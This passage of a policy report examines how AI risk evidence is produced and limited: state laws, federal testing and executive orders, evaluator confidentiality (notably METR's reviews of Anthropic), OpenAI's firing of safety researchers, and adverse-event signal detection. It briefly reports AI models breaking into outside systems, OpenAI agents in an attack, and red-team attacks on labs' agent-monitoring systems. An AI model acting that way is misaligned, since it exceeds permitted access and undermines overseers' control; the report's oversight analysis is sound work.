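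OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI published tests under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune*, adding that a company then has to follow them.

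OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. This does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them without publishing them, which would keep the promise to assess each model. But SB 53 separately requires a published summary of the assessments and their results, so the allegation looks strong on the public record. It is still an allegation by a campaigning group, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

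Without the published framework, nobody outside OpenAI could have compared its promises with its system cards. The law let the Midas Project spot a gap between the two, but did not let it see the assessments themselves.

New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed comparable bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing such frameworks. There is much less agreement on outside checking.

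Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit differs from an outside evaluation of each model. An auditor can check a company's records to decide whether it kept its promises without running new tests, and a company may release several models between audits. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could settle a question like whether OpenAI had assigned its tiers.

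### Who counts as an auditor?

Requiring companies to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do, even as California and dozens of countries look to them to carry out mandatory audits. Two California bills from 2025 address this problem in different ways.

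SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state approve private bodies to check AI models against safety standards. Later drafts call them independent verification organizations. Verification would be voluntary. In the original version, developers that sought it would gain a safe harbor from liability, in the form of a defense against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This protection might attract companies that would otherwise refuse outside checks. It could also lead them to look for the most lenient verifier, so the scheme depends on how strictly the state supervises the verifiers.

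AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. The 2025 version regulated auditors but did not require any developer to hire one. A register could help a law like SB 315 work by giving companies and officials a common list to choose from. Registration alone does not ensure that evaluators can stay independent when they depend on a developer for money or access.

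### Voluntary testing by CAISI

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced the agreements that day in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover testing after release, so that total may include post-release tests.

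CAISI's testers get access that an academic with an ordinary account does not. Developers frequently give them models with safeguards reduced or removed, like the one in Anthropic's biology trial. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is especially useful for cyberattacks and weapons, where a good test may itself contain dangerous information.

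But the announcement doesn't name the models that CAISI tested or give any results. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, notes that CAISI says its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. Those fixes benefit users, but other researchers learn little from the tests and cannot check them for mistakes.

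### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a separate process for models that could be used in cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold score on it. A model that scores above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".

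A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

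A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. It is enough for many automated tests but leaves little time to build harder ones if the model passes everything.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order does divide the work of building the benchmark among the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But all three are government bodies and the benchmark is classified,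 so outside specialists cannot point out any flaws it shares with other capability tests, such as weak elicitation.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would add technical scrutiny at fairly low cost, but the centers' independence would be limited because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which nobody outside the process can currently check.

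The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but, like the benchmark, kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which also tests American models before release.

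In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organizations asked the president on September 9 to release the framework. The other signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

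Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because developers could train models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens to a model above the threshold.

### Does the federal government already approve releases?

By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. Several observers think the government has nevertheless gained something close to a veto. Conner's title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to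 frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. CNBC also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Both accounts could be accurate. A company that sells to the government and fears new regulation has reasons to treat a request as an instruction, even when it can legally refuse. An informal veto may be the worst arrangement for gathering evidence about risk, because it can delay a model without producing a public record of the test, the standard or the decision.

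Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of certain public-facing AI services to carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the state. Carvao sees the same pattern in Washington, where officials want to examine powerful models early because enforcement after release may come too late. But Carvao notes that China's system is closely tied to censorship, and warns that without clear limits an American safety review could gradually become a licensing system.

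Critics of approval mostly worry about delay. Carvao reports that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, feared government reviews would slow innovation to "the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks". Reviews that short would rule out most trials with human participants, unless the developer had already run them and the government only checked the work.

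### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force.

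By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Several incidents in 2026 involved this kind of access.

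The accord could bring outside auditors into six major companies a year before Illinois requires them. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and none of the published deadlines covers releasing their findings. A company could meet every deadline without telling the public or other researchers anything about its models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, a duty to publish at least a summary of each audit would add more evidence than an earlier deadline.

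### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that would replace voluntary testing with mandatory testing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission before releasing a model.

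| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who checks the model | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | Not as a general rule, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, for every advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

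The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, introduced in July 2026 with Republican sponsors, would have required model cards (public documents similar to system cards), risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Companies would then have the advantage of being able to read the rules.

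The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the closest access by placing them inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the law would probably have covered the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack. Permanent access would also ease the lack of time that now limits outside testers. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions. Private verifiers instead have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them.

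An approval rule would also have to define how much evidence is enough. Tests rarely prove that a model is safe, so a regulator that demanded proof could approve almost nothing. If it accepted any clean result, it would approve models that nobody had tested well. A workable rule would need "if-then" thresholds like those in the *Science* proposal and a minimum level of testing effort.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise more transparency from developers, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the current pace,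 developers would release several generations of models before the first evaluators started work.

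## How do confidentiality contracts limit what evaluators and employees can reveal?

Few laws give outside evaluators a right to inspect AI companies, so most evaluators get access by agreement. The company lets them use a model early or read internal records, and in return they accept limits on what they can publish. Employees accept similar limits when they take the job. As a result, the people who know most about a model's risks often cannot share what they know.

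Most of these agreements are private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and notes that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR is unusual in publishing many of its terms.

### Developers' reasons for confidentiality

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

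Security is a strong reason to keep evidence about safeguards confidential. In March 2026, METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. If a full account of such vulnerabilities were published before the company fixed them, attackers would know what to try.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets has to guard them about as well as the companies do.

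There is a safety argument as well as a commercial one for protecting trade secrets. If an evaluator published training methods that helped competitors build more capable models sooner, everyone would have less time to prepare for those models. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms, so confidentiality is no reason to refuse an outside check.

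A company can use the same confidentiality clause to protect a training method or to hide an embarrassing failure, and a reader who sees a redacted passage cannot tell which.

### Contract terms that shape the evidence

An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to keep its client happy. METR took no payment from Anthropic for a long assessment in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did supply free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller evaluator might have to charge the developer or turn down the work.

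Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they test. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to count as independent. It quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to step aside. These ties don't show that METR has softened any finding, and several of its findings about Anthropic are critical, but readers can't check what an evaluator chose not to emphasize.

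**Time and depth of access.** An evaluator with little time has to rely on the developer's account, as METR did when it had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. For a longer assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. With that much material, an evaluator can compare managers' beliefs with the records.

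Preparing to share records with an outsider can also help a company find incidents it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The public learned of that case partly because Anthropic was preparing for METR's review.

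An evaluator can answer every question honestly and still miss the main danger if the developer chose the questions. Several of METR's reviews assess arguments that Anthropic wrote, so they start from the company's own list and categories of risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and examine the whole organization, including models that the company uses only internally.

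Companies may review a draft before publication to check for secrets, remove passages, or block the whole report. In an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, the company had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

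A veto can distort the evidence even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, three of them unfavorable, and companies block two of those three. The public then sees eight reports, of which 12.5 percent are unfavorable instead of 30 percent. An evaluator who expects a veto might also tone down a draft, which would leave no redaction for anyone to notice.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside those companies, and gave up the right to approve the report.

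Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. This matters even if nobody makes a threat, because an evaluator that depends on access to AI companies loses a great deal if one of them stops inviting it back. The company loses only some favorable publicity and can look for another evaluator.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

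METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After Anthropic gave feedback, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology but kept all their conclusions.

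Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

These conclusions are consistent, just as a bank with poor locks is fairly safe while nobody nearby can pick them. But a reader who saw only that METR and Anthropic agreed the risk was "low" would miss how soon that could change. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, the next model could raise it even if the safeguards stay the same.

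The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They kept their overall judgment, which rested on the models' limits, but the examples weakened Anthropic's own argument, which relies partly on catching misbehavior.

Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples. METR could still tell the public which conclusion the examples supported, and this is the main benefit of letting an outsider read a private version. But without seeing the examples, other researchers cannot judge how weak the monitoring was or whether METR interpreted them correctly.

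Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. The team uses Anthropic's equipment and works in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

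On November 5, METR published two documents about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

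METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Other specialists could have been especially useful here, but they cannot see the evidence.

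*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported AI's effect on its research speed differently in the public and private versions of its August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

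In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR examined | Company's power over the text | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | No right to approve the report | Nothing important, except where METR noted it |
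| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Examples missing from Anthropic's public report |
| Research speed assessment, November 5 | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had its strongest formal power over the October 20 review but did not use it. Anthropic removed far more from the November assessment, probably because METR had seen far more information worth protecting. Banning vetoes would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. As evaluators get deeper access, it matters more that they can publish their conclusions and describe the gaps in the evidence.

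### What employees may disclose

Employees usually know more than an evaluator who visits for a few weeks. A non-disclosure agreement stops them from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticizing the company, even if they use only public information. Developers can defend non-disclosure agreements as a way to protect security and trade secrets, but those reasons don't justify a ban on criticism.

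Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms and threatened those who refused with the loss of their vested shares. It dropped the practice after public criticism. Employees can also face pressure without a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

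Under California's SB 53, frontier developers cannot use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or punish one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

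Critics object that these provisions protect too few people. They cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify. Contractors and outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, do not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but much dangerous conduct in AI development breaks no law.

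The narrow definition fits poorly with how companies find problems, even if safety staff are best placed to recognize a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light while people were collecting files, and the person who first sees something wrong in a log may work in any department. Covering all employees would add little risk of leaked trade secrets, because the law protects reports to officials and managers but not to the press.

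### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

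OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR.

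The researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said the company told him, verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

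In a letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking to *The Information*, a news outlet, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people outside the company. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

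The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI could have a fair complaint if the researchers shared more secrets than it had authorized, even if they shared them with a safety evaluator. If the researchers only did the job OpenAI gave them, the company punished the cooperation that outside investigations depend on. Either way, the lack of published reasons gives employees a reason to share less with any evaluator, because they can't tell which conversations led to their colleagues losing their jobs.

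SB 53 would probably offer little protection for the conversations with METR, because the law does not cover reports to outside evaluators. It could still apply if OpenAI fired the researchers for raising qualifying concerns with their managers.

Their fear about METR's access had not fully come true by late October. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR published these results after the dismissals, so OpenAI had not shut it out entirely, though OpenAI and METR may have arranged the exercise earlier.

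### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the conditions of each test, as the *Science* proposal recommends. METR's reports already include short statements on what the company could redact and whether it did. A standard version would also cover payment, working time, depth of access and who chose the questions. These facts reveal no trade secrets. Readers would learn that evidence is missing, but they still would not see it.

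Making evaluators' pay independent of their results is harder. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors. They also want more work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. A levy on all large developers, for example, could fund auditors whom the developers do not choose, but someone would have to collect the money and assign the work. Few people know how to test frontier models, and cooling-off periods would leave even fewer available.

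Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
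- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would let auditors take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

METR's October 20 review relied on a single company document, so it gave only the limited assurance at the bottom of this scale. The November assessment drew on interviews and internal data and came closer to AAL-2. Labels like these would stop readers from treating the two as equally thorough. They could also falsely reassure readers who took AAL-1 to mean that a model was safe, because the label describes only how thoroughly the model was assessed.

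To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. The government would give its standards final approval. Auditors could lose their accreditation, which would discourage them from going easy on clients. The paper warns that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the technology, and a new body with slow procedures would make both more likely. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in a larger role for auditors.

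Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report when evidence has to stay secret, and giving the full version to the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Officials could then have read what Anthropic removed from the November assessment, but journalists and academics still could not. The *Science* article objects to reporting only to governments for this reason.

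Some people want evaluators to break their agreements. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, one commenter favored showing Congress and the public what METR knows about OpenAI. Another objected that this would be highly dishonest. A breach might reveal something important once, but other companies would then have good reason to refuse access. Legislators could instead extend whistleblower protection to outside evaluators, so that no contract could stop them from reporting a grave danger to a regulator. Developers might respond by showing evaluators less, unless the law also required access.

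## How do adverse-event reports become evidence?

Adverse-event reports describe problems that users, hospitals and businesses see once a model is in use, adding to what evaluators and employees see inside the company that built it. A single report rarely proves that a model caused harm, because the person who files it may have misunderstood what happened or left out something important. Reports become useful evidence when someone collects many of them, compares them and investigates the patterns.

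### From an event to a warning

Suppose a father asks a chatbot, Model A, how much medicine to give a sick child, and the answer is ten times the correct dose. The child goes to hospital and recovers. Several steps have to follow before this event can lead to a public warning, and the process can stop at any of them.

First, someone has to notice that an AI model was involved. The hospital sees an overdose and may never ask where the father got the number. The developer has a record of the conversation but doesn't know that he followed the advice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that evidence is typically divided this way in AI incidents. They see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory, because developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it.

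Whoever notices the event then has to decide whether it is reportable, and vague rules make it easy to decide that it isn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) gives an example from the car industry. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did not make clear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that the problems were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles over the issues the agency had identified.

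Next, the father needs somewhere to send a report. Wei and Heim note that some AI developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always ask what the harm was. To be useful to an investigator, the report should include the conversation, the date, the version of the model and what happened to the child.

An analyst then groups the report with similar ones and removes duplicates, since the father, the hospital and a journalist might all report the same overdose. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts reports by how serious the outcome was, whether the reaction was already known, and whether the product caused it. The analyst looks for a signal, a pattern that stands out enough to justify an investigation.

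Investigators have to establish the cause. They could ask the same version of Model A the father's question many times to see how often the error recurs, and check whether he misread the answer. This is harder when another company has built its own product on the model. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, warns that investigators frequently cannot tell which AI system was involved or how someone had modified it. Confidentiality clauses also tend to stop the companies from seeing each other's data.

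If the investigators confirm the problem, the developer can fix it and a regulator can warn the public. For example, academics in a medical project called RADAR have investigated suspicious drug reactions case by case since 1998. Gailmard and colleagues report that the project found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed. Its findings led to FDA announcements and changes to drug labels.

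### A worked example of signal detection

Suppose a database holds 7,000 reports about AI models. Of these, 1,000 concern Model A, and 30 of those describe dangerous dosage advice. The other 6,000 concern other models, and 60 of them describe the same harm. Analysts can compare the two shares using the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), a standard measure in drug safety:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (60 ÷ 6,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.

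Dosage advice therefore makes up three times as large a share of Model A's reports as of the other models' reports. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the difference passes a statistical test. Model A meets all three conditions.

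Now suppose a newspaper runs a story about the child. Over the next month, 30 more people report dosage errors by Model A, including some that happened long before the story. The model has not changed, but its ratio rises to about 5.8.

| Situation | Reports of dosage errors by Model A | All reports about Model A | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newspaper story | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| After 30 reports prompted by the story | 60 | 1,030 | 5.8 |
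| No story, but 1,000 complaints about an outage | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5 |

The last row shows the opposite distortion. If Model A stops working for a day and 1,000 customers complain through the same form, Model A's ratio falls to 1.5, and dosage errors no longer stand out even though they are just as common as before.

A confidence interval allows only for chance variation, so it doesn't correct for publicity. The extra reports prompted by the newspaper story move the interval to between 4.1 and 8.3, which can be mistaken for strong evidence of a bigger problem.

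An analyst can reduce this distortion by recording when each event happened as well as when someone reported it, and by recalculating the ratio from reports filed before the story. If the later reports describe real errors, they still show that the earlier count was too low. They don't show that Model A has become more dangerous, or that it is worse than its rivals, whose users had no similar story to prompt them to file reports.

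### How many events go unreported?

Most harmful drug reactions never reach a reporting system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 percent.

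The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* shows that reporting varies widely even for severe reactions. Canada's national system received reports of only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. A study at one Australian center found reports for about 72 percent of patients with severe skin reactions.

Reporting can be much more complete in aviation. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

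| Event | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada | 4% |
| Drug reactions in general (median) | 6% |
| Particular serious drug reactions (median) | 15% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian center | 72% |
| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft in the US | 91% |

Aviation's figure is high partly because many people can report the same strike. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff provided 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent that also came from other sources. A bird strike is also easier to recognize than a drug reaction, which can look like the illness the drug was meant to treat. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice is probably closer to a drug reaction, because it may appear later and have several possible causes.

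The estimated number of errors depends heavily on which of these rates applies. If the first 30 reports about Model A represent 6 percent of its dosage errors, there were about 500 errors. If they represent 18 percent, there were about 170, and if 2 percent, about 1,500. All three rates fall within the middle half of the estimates for medicines. Analysts would need to measure reporting rates for AI before they could do even this rough scaling.

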